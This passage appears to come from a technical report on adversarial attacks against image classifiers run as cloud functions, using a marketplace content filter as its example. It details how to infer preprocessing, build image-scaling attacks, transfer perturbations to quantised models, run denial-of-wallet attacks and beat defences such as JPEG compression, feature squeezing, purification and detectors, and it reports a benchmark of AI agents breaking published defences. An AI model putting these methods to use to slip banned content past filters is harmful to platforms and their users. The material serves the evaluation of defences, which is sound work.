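This requires knowing how the service resizes images, which the attacker can find out by guessing and checking. Sitawarin and colleagues start with two images that differ by one step in one pixel and receive different labels. Altering them further will almost always change at least one label. The attacker guesses a resizing method and alters both images in ways that would have no effect if the guess were right. If a label changes, the guess was wrong.

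An attacker needed about 49 queries to identify the preprocessing method of public models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, when considering only common settings, and 632 when considering every size from 200 to 800 pixels. The attacker only has to do this once and can then attack any number of photographs. If a developer deploys a public model with its documented preprocessing, the attacker can skip most of the guessing.

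Real services combine several preprocessing steps, and attackers who account for them regain much less of their effectiveness. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested a typical sequence: resizing from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropping to 224 and rounding to whole pixel values. A targeted label-only attack needed an average change of 122.4 when it ignored these steps and 97.9 when it accounted for them, only a fifth less. The claim that a prepared attacker loses nothing therefore holds for cropping alone and some resizing alone, but not for this more realistic sequence.

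Wu and colleagues' warning also doesn't apply to every query attack. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues changed the top label on commercial services after about 20 queries, even though those services decoded and resized the images themselves. The attack starts from blocky noise, in which neighbouring pixels change together, so averaging removes little of it. Those tests used a generous rule for success, but preprocessing did not stop the top labels from changing.

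### When the model receives a different picture

Resizing can also be the target of an attack in its own right. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker changes a picture so that it looks the same at full size but becomes a different picture when the service shrinks it. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) sets two conditions for a successful attack image $A$, made from a source picture $S$ and a hidden picture $T$:

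$$\mathrm{scale}(A) \approx T, \qquad A \approx S.$$

In this attack, the classifier correctly labels the picture it receives. The attacker therefore needs to know only the resizing method and the input size, and can do without a surrogate, gradient or score. The attacker alters only the pixels that resizing keeps. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) illustrates this with a picture of a dog that turns into a cat when resized.

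The marketplace seller could upload a photograph of a banned item that shrinks to a picture of a teapot. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes this kind of attack, in which people see restricted content but the machine passes it as harmless, and also the reverse. It found that the default resizing in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, was vulnerable. The trick is less useful to the seller if the marketplace makes its thumbnails the same way, because the thumbnails would show buyers the teapot.

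How well the hidden picture can be concealed depends on how many pixels of the upload the resizing method uses. For a reduction from 1,024 × 1,024 to 224 × 224, the arithmetic gives:

| Resizing method | Upload pixels per resized pixel | Share of the upload used |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nearest pixel | 1 | 5% |
| Bilinear | 4 | 19% |
| Bicubic | 16 | 77% |
| Average over the whole area | About 21 | 100% |

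Suppose the photograph is black and the hidden picture is white. Nearest-pixel resizing requires the attacker to turn only one pixel in 21 white, so the photograph still looks dark. Bilinear resizing requires four in 21. Bicubic resizing uses more pixels but gives most of the weight to the central four, so it offers less protection than the table suggests. Averaging over the whole area requires every pixel to be white, which makes the hidden picture plainly visible in the upload.

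An attacker can hide changes more easily in a larger upload if the resizing method does not average all the pixels. Shrinking a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 × 224 with plain bilinear resizing uses less than 2% of its pixels. A developer can prevent this by choosing area averaging, or by using bilinear or bicubic resizing with the option usually called antialiasing, which averages over more pixels as the reduction grows.

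*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) develops ways to detect images made for these attacks, partly because prevention leaves no record that anyone tried one. Detection lets a service identify who uploaded the image.

Averaging pixels does little against ordinary adversarial images. If every pixel in an area rises by 4/255, the average also rises by 4/255, so a perturbation aligned with the averaged areas reaches the model at full strength. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* tested a query attack that exploits the resizing and the classifier together, and found that most existing defences against image-scaling attacks did not stop it.

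### Size limits and the choice of model

Current size limits on cloud functions rule out few image classifiers. If the developer supplies a function as a zip file, AWS allows 250 MB for the unpacked code and libraries. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights and takes up 102 MB at the usual four bytes per weight, which leaves limited room for a machine-learning library. If the developer supplies a container instead, the limit is 10 GB. That is also enough for ViT-H-14, the large vision transformer from the query tests, which has about 632 million weights and would take up 2.5 GB.

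The limits are tighter for Web Functions, the variant in which one instance handles many requests. Each instance has 2 GB of memory, and the package can't exceed 512 MB. ViT-H-14 would not fit in that package even at one byte per weight.

Developers probably choose small models more because of price and speed than because of hard limits. Lambda allocates processing power in proportion to memory, with one virtual CPU at 1,769 MB, and larger models take longer to load during a cold start. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *HAS-GPU* that serverless platforms typically run smaller models. They also report that most of the research systems they survey use CPUs, and that platforms with GPUs usually assign a whole one to each instance, which is expensive.

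None of this specifically favours public weights. A developer who wants to avoid managing servers may well want to avoid training a model too, but it is unknown how many deployed functions use a public model unchanged.

The 6 MB request limit affects preprocessing. Image files usually reach Lambda encoded as text, which makes them a third larger, so the largest photograph that fits is about 4.5 MB. A developer may therefore have the seller's browser shrink pictures before sending them. This doesn't protect the classifier, because the seller controls the browser and can send any file the endpoint accepts.

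### Does an attack survive quantisation?

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing its numbers with less precision, typically as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. The conversion divides each weight $w$ by a step size $s$ and rounds:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad w \approx s\,q.$$

Many quantised models round the values passed between layers as well as the weights. Rounding is a step function, so its gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them, and an attacker can't run gradient-based attacks such as FGSM or PGD on the model directly. The attacker can still compute the perturbation on a full-precision surrogate and use it against the quantised model.

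Earlier studies concluded that such transfers usually fail. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found very poor transfer between full-precision and quantised models, and *David and Goliath* (2024) found the same for 8-bit and 16-bit models on microcontrollers. Both suggest that transfers fail because rounding can erase a small change and because the two models' gradients may point in different directions.

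Newer results contradict this for 8-bit models. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on the labels that a small CIFAR-10 classifier gave to 50,000 images, then ran PGD on the surrogate with a limit of 8/255. The resulting images lowered the accuracy of the 8-bit version by 47.3 percentage points and that of the full-precision version by 44.6. On a second task, deciding whether a picture contains a person, accuracy fell by 10.4 points for the 8-bit version and 12.1 for the full-precision version.

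*AERIAL* (2026) reports that attacks transfer nearly perfectly in both directions between full-precision and quantized models, though it tested models that interpret brain-wave recordings. Attacks computed on the full-precision model left one 8-bit model with an accuracy of 22.8%, compared with 22.6% for attacks computed on the 8-bit model itself.

The linear model gives reason to expect this. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve and 255 steps cover four standard deviations on either side of zero. Rounding then moves a typical weight by less than 1% of a standard deviation, and the cosine $R$ between the original and rounded weights is above 0.9999. Even with 15 steps, roughly what four bits allow, $R$ is about 0.99. *AERIAL* measured a cosine of 0.998 between the gradients of its full-precision model and an 8-bit one.

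The attacks in the older studies may explain part of the disagreement. Several of those in *David and Goliath* search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, leaving images so close to the decision boundary that slight rounding can move them back across it. PGD with a fixed limit usually pushes an image well past the boundary.

Quantisation seems to hinder attacks that rely on small differences in scores. The table shows how many percentage points of CIFAR-10 accuracy each attack removed. Huckelberry and colleagues took the last two rows from *David and Goliath*.

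| Attack | 8-bit model | Full-precision model |
|---|---:|---:|
| PGD on a surrogate, then transfer | 47.3 | 44.6 |
| Square Attack under L∞, using scores | 5.2 | 82.2 |
| Boundary Attack, using labels | 81.0 | 80.6 |

One likely reason is that these 8-bit models also return coarsely rounded scores, which hide the small improvements that Square Attack relies on. Boundary Attack doesn't use scores and succeeded about equally often on both, although it needed larger changes on the 8-bit model. A cloud function doesn't have to round its scores this way, so even this obstacle may be absent.

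Huckelberry and colleagues show that a transfer attack can avoid an obstacle that quantisation creates for some query attacks. They also conclude that their method exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware, but their figures don't support this, because the method worked about as well on the full-precision models.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found that adversarial patches, which change one visible area of a picture as strongly as the attacker likes, kept high success rates across precisions and architectures. *Quantization Aware Attack* (2023) found that using a surrogate with extremely low precision can improve the transfer of attacks to models with other architectures.

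Small differences between a model and its compressed version can also help an attacker. *A Tale of Two Models* (2022) made images that fooled the compressed version while the original still labelled them correctly. A developer who tests only the original could miss them.

### Scaling, cold starts and the bill

Lambda's separate instances give the same answers as long as they hold the same model, so a query attack works the same whichever instance replies. An exception is a gradual update, for which Web Functions let a developer split traffic between two revisions. If these contain different models, images near the decision boundary may receive conflicting labels, which would disrupt an attack until the update ends. Separate instances matter more to a defender, who has to store any record of earlier requests outside them.

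Automatic scaling can make some attacks much faster, though it helps attacks based on random search much less. AWS lets an account run 1,000 instances at once by default. If each takes half a second to answer a query, together they can handle 2,000 queries per second. At this rate, the 2.7 million queries needed by the label-only attack from 2018 would take under half an hour instead of at least 16 days. The actual attack would take longer because each step has to wait for the one before.

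Any service that scales automatically offers the same advantage. AWS's gateway accepts 10,000 requests per second by default, and a developer who wants to slow down a single caller has to set a stricter limit.

Cold starts matter less because an attacker can infer from a slow reply only that the platform had to start a new instance, not which pixels to change. Pathade and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds for a cold start on Lambda and 0.3 seconds for a warm one, with similar gaps on Azure and Google.

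The owner's bill is a more realistic target. *Silent Failures in Stateless Systems* (Nguyen, Elmroth and Bhuyan, 2025) describes "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which repeatedly call an expensive function, such as one that runs a machine-learning model. Even a slow, steady stream of requests can become costly without exceeding a rate limit.

At a price of $0.000017 per second for each gigabyte of memory, roughly Lambda's long-standing rate, a function with 2 GB that runs for 0.3 seconds per request costs about $10 per million requests. An attack with 2.7 million queries therefore costs the owner less than $30. An attacker who keeps 1,000 such instances busy all day costs the owner about $2,900.

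Pathade and colleagues say that an attacker can also design adversarial inputs to take longer to process, but they report no measurements. This is unlikely to work on a standard image classifier, because it performs the same calculations on every 224 × 224 image. Networks that stop early when they are confident are an exception, since an attacker can try to keep them uncertain.

Decoding is a more plausible weak point. A plain white image of 20,000 × 20,000 pixels compresses to a file of a megabyte or two but takes up 1.2 GB of memory once decoded. Slow inputs let an attacker reach the maximum bill with fewer requests, though they don't raise that maximum, which depends on how many instances can run at once. Keeping 1,000 instances busy takes about 3,300 requests per second if each request lasts 0.3 seconds, but only 33 if each lasts 30 seconds. The function can avoid this by reading the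 image's dimensions from the start of the file and rejecting oversized images before decoding them.

Too many requests can also make the classifier unavailable. Pathade and colleagues report that 50 simultaneous requests were enough to deny service when the models were larger than 500 MB. That is far below Lambda's default limit of 1,000 instances. AWS gives new accounts lower limits, which could explain the result, but the researchers don't state the limits on their accounts. If the marketplace publishes listings when the filter doesn't respond, a seller can get past the filter by overloading it instead of using an adversarial image.

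### The one study that attacked cloud functions

Pathade and colleagues deployed the same models on AWS Lambda, Azure Functions and Google Cloud Functions, with 512 MB to 2 GB of memory. The image classifiers were ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones. The study reports three results that bear on adversarial images:

- Targeted attacks on the image classifiers succeeded 94% of the time.
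- Adversarial examples made on copies of the models fooled the originals 78% of the time. For image classifiers, the copies matched the original's answers 83% of the time after 8,000 queries and 96% after 25,000.
- A defence called Serverless AI Shield detected 95.1% of adversarial inputs.

The paper doesn't name the attack behind the 94%, the perturbation limit, the dataset or the number of images. It also doesn't say how many queries the attack used, or whether the researchers computed it with the models' weights. NES reached 99.2% targeted success on a local model in 2018 with a limit of 0.05 and all confidence values, so 94% would be unremarkable under similar conditions, but extraordinary with a limit of 4/255 and no queries.

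The 78% is just as hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report whether any wrong label counted as a success or how closely the copy used for the attack matched the original.

The researchers also didn't run the same attack on an ordinary server, so the results aren't evidence that cloud functions raise the risk. At most, they are evidence that attacks can work on classifiers deployed this way, which was already likely because the models are standard ones. A useful comparison would send the same images to the same model on both platforms. If preprocessing and numerical precision were also the same, the success rates should be nearly identical.

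Serverless AI Shield is a layer of software around the function that checks each request before the model runs. The paper says it detects adversarial inputs through "statistical analysis" but doesn't specify which statistics. It reports an overall detection rate of 94.2% for known attack patterns. It reports no tests against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the check and tries to get past it. The two references next to the 95.1% figure are about other subjects, namely how attackers work out which data a model was trained on and how they extract that data.

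The reported false positive rate of 2.3% would also be a problem if it applies to individual uploads, which the paper leaves unclear. If the marketplace received a million photographs, 100 of them adversarial, the check would catch about 95 of the adversarial ones and flag about 23,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 240 would be genuine. The whole framework also added 8.7% to response times and 11.4% to running costs.

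## What can checking or transforming a single image stop?

Checks on a single upload stop malformed and oversized files, as well as many adversarial images made without accounting for the check. Attackers who do account for it usually get past it. Nearly all the evidence comes from tests on local models whose weights the attacker had, though one test used an endpoint hosted by AWS. Serverless AI Shield is the only such check that any known study has tested in cloud functions, and that study reports no test against attackers who knew about the check.

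### Ordinary file checks

The marketplace's function can first read the opening bytes of the upload, which identify the format whatever the file's name, and reject anything except JPEG and PNG. It can then check the file size and the dimensions in the header against fixed limits. Decoding the image is also risky because a flaw in the decoder can let a specially built file run the attacker's code. In 2023, attackers exploited such a flaw in libwebp, the standard decoder for WebP images. A developer can reduce the risk by accepting few formats, updating the decoder and restricting what the function can access.

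Metadata can make the model receive a different picture from the one buyers see. Many phones store a photograph sideways, with a tag that tells software how to rotate it. Browsers apply the tag, but some image libraries skip it by default, so the classifier may get the picture on its side. Goodman, Hao and colleagues (2020) found in *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* that rotation lowered InceptionV3's accuracy on ImageNet from 77% to 30%. The worst angles were around 135 degrees, so quarter turns may do less harm.

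Transparency in a PNG file creates a similar mismatch if a web page shows the image against white and the function fills the background with black. The function can prevent both problems by applying the rotation, flattening the image onto the background buyers will see, and discarding the metadata.

A check on pixel values matters only if the endpoint accepts arrays of numbers. A decoded 8-bit image cannot contain a value below 0 or above 255, but a caller who sends an array could include 300 or an entry that isn't a number. Accepting only image files prevents this and subjects the attacker's changes to encoding and resizing.

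None of this affects a well-made adversarial image. Its pixel values lie in the normal range by definition, and it can have the same format, dimensions and metadata as the original. The perturbation may make the file slightly larger, because noise compresses badly, but the grain in any photograph taken in poor light has the same effect.

### JPEG compression

To stop a valid adversarial image, the function has to change the picture or judge its content. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested whether saving an image as a JPEG again would undo the attack. ImageNet classifiers are trained on JPEGs, and a perturbation almost certainly turns a picture into one that JPEG compression could not have produced. Compressing it again might therefore bring it closer to the kind of images the network was trained on.

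JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of patterns, from completely flat to very fine. It divides the amount of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. At quality 75, the usual step for brightness is 8 for the flat pattern and 50 for the finest one. Raising every pixel in a block by one intensity level changes the amount of the flat pattern by 8, a full step, so the change remains after rounding. An equally strong change to the finest pattern also changes its amount by 8, but rounding removes it wherever the original photograph has little fine detail.

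Dziugaite and colleagues ran FGSM on the ImageNet validation images with OverFeat, a convolutional network from 2013. Before the attack, the network's top label had an average probability of about 0.6. A perturbation of 1/255 reduced that label's probability to below 0.15, and JPEG compression at quality 75 raised it back to just over 0.4. In one case, the attack changed the network's label for an image of an agama, a kind of lizard, to "rock crab" with a confidence of 0.93, and compression restored "agama" at 0.96. At 5/255 and 10/255, compression made almost no difference, although Dziugaite and colleagues describe even these perturbations as barely visible to an untrained eye.

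To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have helped, they also shuffled JPEG's changes to each image among the pixels and added them as noise. The network's confidence in the original label did not recover, so the gain depended on where and how JPEG altered the picture. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the gain mainly to the removal of fine detail. It also reports that JPEG2000, a later format, worked better than JPEG against FGSM and its repeated version, especially at high compression.

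JPEG compression gives the marketplace modest protection. Transfer experiments commonly allow perturbations of up to 16/255, well above the level at which JPEG stopped helping, and a query attack that uploads JPEGs adapts to the compression as it runs.

### Fewer intensity levels and smoothing

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. In the linear model, this does not reduce the attack's effect on the score if the values are spread evenly between the rounding cut-offs. With three bits there are eight levels, about 36 intensity steps apart. Rounding removes a 4-step change from about 89% of the values, but the other 11% cross a cut-off and move by about 36 steps. The average change is therefore still 4 steps, and over 150,528 values the score rises by about 2.36, the same as with no rounding.

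Unlike photographs, MNIST digits have pixels that are nearly pure black or white. Rounding each pixel to black or white at half intensity completely removes a perturbation of 0.3, which is too small to push a pixel past the cut-off. A good result on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that rounding will work on photographs.

Smoothing replaces each pixel with an average or median of its neighbours. It removes isolated specks and fine noise but leaves any change that neighbouring pixels share.

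Xu, Evans and Qi combined the two ideas in *Feature Squeezing* (2017) and used them to detect attacks. The service classifies the original upload and several simplified, or "squeezed", versions $s(x)$, then measures how far the confidence values move:

$$D(x) = \max_s \|p(x) - p(s(x))\|_1.$$

If the classifier gives the original a 0.9 probability of being "permitted" and a smoothed version 0.3, the probabilities of the two classes each change by 0.6, so $D$ is 1.2. An ordinary photograph should give a much smaller $D$. Xu and colleagues detected about 98% of adversarial images on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and wrongly flagged roughly 4% to 8% of clean images.

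The attacks in those tests ignored the detector. Later in 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong* (He et al.) attacked the classifier and the detector together. The attack searched for images that got the same wrong label before and after squeezing, and found them with small perturbations.

### Getting past a step that has no gradient

Like quantisation, rounding and JPEG compression leave PGD without a usable gradient. Several early defences got good results because of this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to attack these defences anyway.

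Suppose the service applies a transformation $g$ and then a classifier with loss $L$. A transformation meant to preserve the picture must satisfy $g(x) \approx x$, so its slope is on average close to 1. The attacker runs the real transformation going forward but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z L(z)\big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

If the service rounds each pixel to one of eight levels, an intensity of 90 becomes 73. It would still become 73 if the attacker raised it to 91, so the true gradient is zero. The approximation instead uses the classifier's gradient at 73. If that gradient points upward, the attacker keeps raising the pixel, and at 92 the rounded value jumps to 109. Individual steps may be wrong, but over many steps the attack still succeeds.

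Athalye and colleagues used this approximation on four of the five transformations that Guo and colleagues had proposed for ImageNet. The fifth, cropping and rescaling, only required averaging over its random choices. Approximation alone defeated JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction. The two strongest transformations were also random, so the attack combined approximation with averaging. One of them drops pixels and fills in the gaps smoothly, and the other rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. In the original tests, the best transformations kept accuracy above 60%. The adaptive attack reduced it to zero and produced the attackers' chosen label every time, with a typical change of about 13 intensity steps, the smallest limit that Guo and colleagues had considered. The 60% figure does not apply to JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction.

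### Averaging over randomness

A service can also transform each upload differently, so the attacker cannot predict what the model will receive. Xie and colleagues proposed resizing a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and placing it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Their strongest attack, which targeted a small fixed set of combinations, left InceptionV3 correct on 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They considered it computationally impossible to attack many more combinations.

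It isn't necessary to try them all. The attacker wants an image that works on average over the random transformations $t$, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big].$$

A few random samples per step give a good estimate of the average gradient. If the combinations' gradients overlap as little as those of the surrogates in the earlier toy calculation, one sample has a cosine of 0.45 with the true average, and the mean of 30 samples has a cosine of 0.94. With this method, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero at a limit of about 8/255, counting an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

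The marketplace seller needs to succeed only once. If a random transformation lets a picture through 20% of the time, a seller who uploads the same file ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. The function can stop repeat uploads from helping by deriving the random choice from the file's contents, but the seller could then change one pixel to get a new draw. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, uses randomness better and comes with a mathematical guarantee.

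### Diffusion purification

Purification tries to rebuild a clean image before classifying it. An early version, PixelDefend, used a generative model to move each uploaded image towards a similar but more probable one. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% against attacks that changed each pixel value by at most about 8/255 of its range. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 9% by computing gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

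Newer purifiers use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a model learns to remove noise from pictures. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It first mixes the upload with random noise $u$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,u,$$

and then removes the noise in many small steps. A smaller $\alpha_t$ means more noise. Enough noise drowns out the perturbation, and the model fills in plausible detail in its place. Too much noise also drowns out the object, and the model may then paint in a different one.

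Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 71% with perturbations limited to 8/255. Lee and Kim reduced this to about 47% in 2023. As in the earlier attacks, they approximated gradients, here by using a shortened version of the denoising process, and averaged them over several random runs. DiffPure kept some of its benefit in this test, unlike the earlier transformations. But Athalye and colleagues measured the same 47% accuracy for an adversarially trained network from 2017, which needs no purifier. This comparison is rough because the two attacks differed.

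The first two rows of the results table cover thermometer encoding, a rounding defence that replaces each colour value with a series of 0s and 1s.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Strongest of five transformations | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
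| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | About 71% | About 47% |

### Does hiding the gradient help an endpoint?

These adaptive attacks used the model's weights, which the marketplace seller doesn't have, but the original figures are still mostly the wrong ones to use for a cloud function. The original tests also gave the attacker the weights, and the defences did well by spoiling the gradient. An endpoint exposes no gradient. Transfer attacks take their gradient from a surrogate and random search uses none, so a step that only spoils the target's gradient doesn't hinder either.

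In its inventors' tests, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access, but only 67% against images computed on a separate, adversarially trained model. An attacker without the weights therefore did better than one with them. Athalye and colleagues treat such a reversal as a sign that a defence merely hides the gradient. Other signs are that one-step attacks beat iterative ones, that random sampling finds adversarial images that PGD missed, and that an attack with no perturbation limit still fails on some images.

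A transformation can still hinder an outsider by removing part of the perturbation, as JPEG compression does for perturbations of 1/255. This helps less if the attacker has prepared for it. The transfer attack DIM already resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient, which is nearly the same as Xie and colleagues' defence. Attackers can also identify a fixed transformation by sending queries, as Sitawarin and colleagues did with preprocessing. A secret random process may be harder to account for. Athalye and colleagues allow that the image-patch defence may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works.

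Goodman, Hao and colleagues recommend that cloud image services blur uploads and use adversarially trained models. They also list feature squeezing and random resizing as options, although they cite the paper in which Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing. Their own defence, which combined filters with training on altered pictures, raised the share of images that withstood speckled noise from 50% to 95% and the share that withstood rotation from 70% to 80%. These gains are useful against the crude alterations that had fooled commercial services in 2019, but the tests included no adaptive attack. Blurring also lowers accuracy if the model has not trained on blurred pictures. In the same paper, it reduced InceptionV3's accuracy from 77% to 20%.

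A fair test of any defence must start after the defence is final and use an attacker who knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries, and should not limit the attacker's computing time. They also recommend running several attacks and scoring each image by the one that works best on it. If one attack fools the classifier on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half, accuracy is 50% against each attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can try both.

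### Detecting an adversarial image

A detector checks whether an image is adversarial without changing it. It is usually a second classifier trained on clean and adversarial images, or a statistic computed from the main network's internal values. An attacker then needs a single image that fools both the main classifier and the detector.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner got past all ten published detectors they examined by adding the detector to the attack's loss. A 2018 detector measured how an image's internal representation was positioned among its neighbours. Athalye and colleagues found that it missed adversarial images that the classifier labelled with high confidence, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

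Adding the two losses together can fail, because progress on one may undo progress on the other. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) addresses this by choosing steps that affect one loss at a time. Let $g_f$ be the direction that most increases the classifier's error and $g_d$ the direction that most increases the detector's alarm. The attacker subtracts from $g_f$ the part that lies along $g_d$:

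$$g = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_d}{\|g_d\|_2^2}\, g_d.$$

With two pixels, $g_f = (1, 0)$ and $g_d = (1, 1)$, removing the part of $g_f$ that lies along $g_d$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$. A small step in this direction still raises the classifier's error, while the two pixel changes cancel in the detector. If the cosine between $g_f$ and $g_d$ is $c$, the step has $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ times the effect on the classifier of an equally long step along $g_f$. Even at $c = 0.5$ that is 87%, so a detector hinders the attacker little unless it reacts to nearly the same changes as the classifier.

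A theorem by Florian Tramèr explains why good detectors are so hard to build. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), he proved that anyone with a detector that works up to a limit $\varepsilon$ could turn it into a robust classifier for the limit $\varepsilon/2$. Given an upload $x'$, the robust classifier searches the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it until one passes the detector, then returns the original classifier's label for that image.

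To see why this works, suppose that $x'$ is an altered version of a clean photograph $x$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. The search always finds an image that passes the detector, because $x$ itself is in range and passes. The image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x'$, so it is at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$. The detector rejects every misclassified image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the image found must be classified correctly.

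Nobody could run this search on a real photograph, because there are far too many images to try, but the theorem is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 13 detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. It is far more likely that the attacks used to test those detectors were too weak than that researchers had unknowingly solved a much harder problem. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches careless attackers, or one that works only because its details are secret.

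AWS's *Detect adversarial inputs using Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor and Amazon SageMaker Debugger* also says individual images are hard to judge, and tests batches instead. Its classifier is a ResNet18 on an endpoint run by SageMaker, Amazon's model-hosting service. In each of 100 trials, a statistical test compared the network's internal values for 100 adversarial images with those for 100 clean ones. The test detected a difference in 3% of trials at the first layer, 84% at the eighth and 100% at the fourteenth. The significance threshold was 5%, so the first layer's result was no better than chance.

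Every suspect batch in that measurement contained only standard PGD images. A seller who uploads one adversarial photograph among hundreds of ordinary ones would barely shift the average. The monitoring job also runs once an hour, after the endpoint has answered, so it can help the owner investigate an attack but can't block the upload.

### When nearly every alarm is false

When attacks are rare, false alarms swamp any detector, as they would Serverless AI Shield. If one upload in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with 95% detection and 2% false alarms catches 95 of the 100 attacks in a million uploads and flags about 20,000 harmless photographs. The share of alarms that are genuine is

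$$\frac{95}{95 + 19{,}998} \approx 0.47\%.$$

An employee who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need about 167 hours to find the 95 attacks. If the marketplace rejected every flagged picture automatically, it would block about 210 honest listings for each attack it stopped.

Even catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of genuine alarms to only 0.5%. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01%, or one in 10,500 ordinary photographs. Measuring a rate that low requires a large test, because 1,000 clean images, a common number in this research, would produce an average of only 0.1 false alarms.

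A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Requiring both to raise an alarm would reduce false alarms to 0.04%, or about 400 per million uploads, while still catching about 90 of the 100 attacks. About 18% of alarms would then be genuine. In practice, both detectors may well raise false alarms on the same grainy or heavily edited photographs. The share of genuine alarms also rises where attacks are more common. If one upload in 100 were adversarial, as it might be among listings from newly opened accounts, 32% of the original detector's alarms would be genuine.

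### AI agents that break defences

Breaking a defence used to take an expert's time, which gave little-known defences some protection. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do the work. It includes 51 implementations of published defences in their original, often untidy research code, and 24 defences that a teaching course had rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent gets the code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within that limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

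The agent works in four stages: run the defended model on an image, make every step differentiable, try the one-step attack FGSM, and extend it to a repeated attack. In the second stage, an attacker has to approximate rounding, compression or similar steps. In the first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running and made 22 differentiable. Its FGSM attack worked on 13, and its final attack broke 11.

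In the version published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher scores:

| Attacker | Published | Teaching versions broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

The 63% of research defences that survived were not necessarily robust. Half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures came before it had got the defence running, and no model in the March test broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. Outdated software is poor protection, since a person could rewrite the code. A successful attack also doesn't always refute the original paper, because some of the implementations may be simpler or less well tuned than the defences' inventors intended.

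An attack attempt in the March test cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. AI models have become much better at programming since July 2025, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now. The agents had the defence's code and weights, which an outsider querying an endpoint lacks. But a developer who deploys a published defence unchanged gives attackers much of what they need to practise the attack beforehand.

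### What each check costs

Every check adds time to the request, and the owner of a cloud function pays for that time. DiffPure needs about 100 passes through its diffusion model to purify one small CIFAR-10 picture. If each pass took 0.3 seconds in a function with 2 GB of memory, purification would take 30 seconds and raise the price of a million requests from about $10 to about $1,000. The other delays in the table are estimates based on the number of model passes each check requires.

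| Check | What it stops | Cost in accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| File type, size and dimensions | Malformed and oversized files | None for ordinary photographs | Negligible |
| Applying rotation tags and flattening transparency | Pictures that look different to buyers and to the model | None, and it may correct some errors | A few milliseconds |
| Resizing by area averaging | Image-scaling attacks | Very small | A few milliseconds |
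| JPEG compression | Very small perturbations whose maker ignored it | Small | A few milliseconds |
| Feature squeezing | Most attacks that ignore it | False alarms on about 4–8% of clean images | About three extra model passes |
| Random resizing and padding | Attacks computed for one fixed layout | Small | About a fifth more computation |
| Diffusion purification | Most attacks that ignore it and some that don't | From about 95% to 89% on CIFAR-10 | About 100 passes through a second network |
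| Trained detector | Attacks similar to those in its training data | At 2% false alarms, 20,000 per million uploads | Up to one extra model pass |
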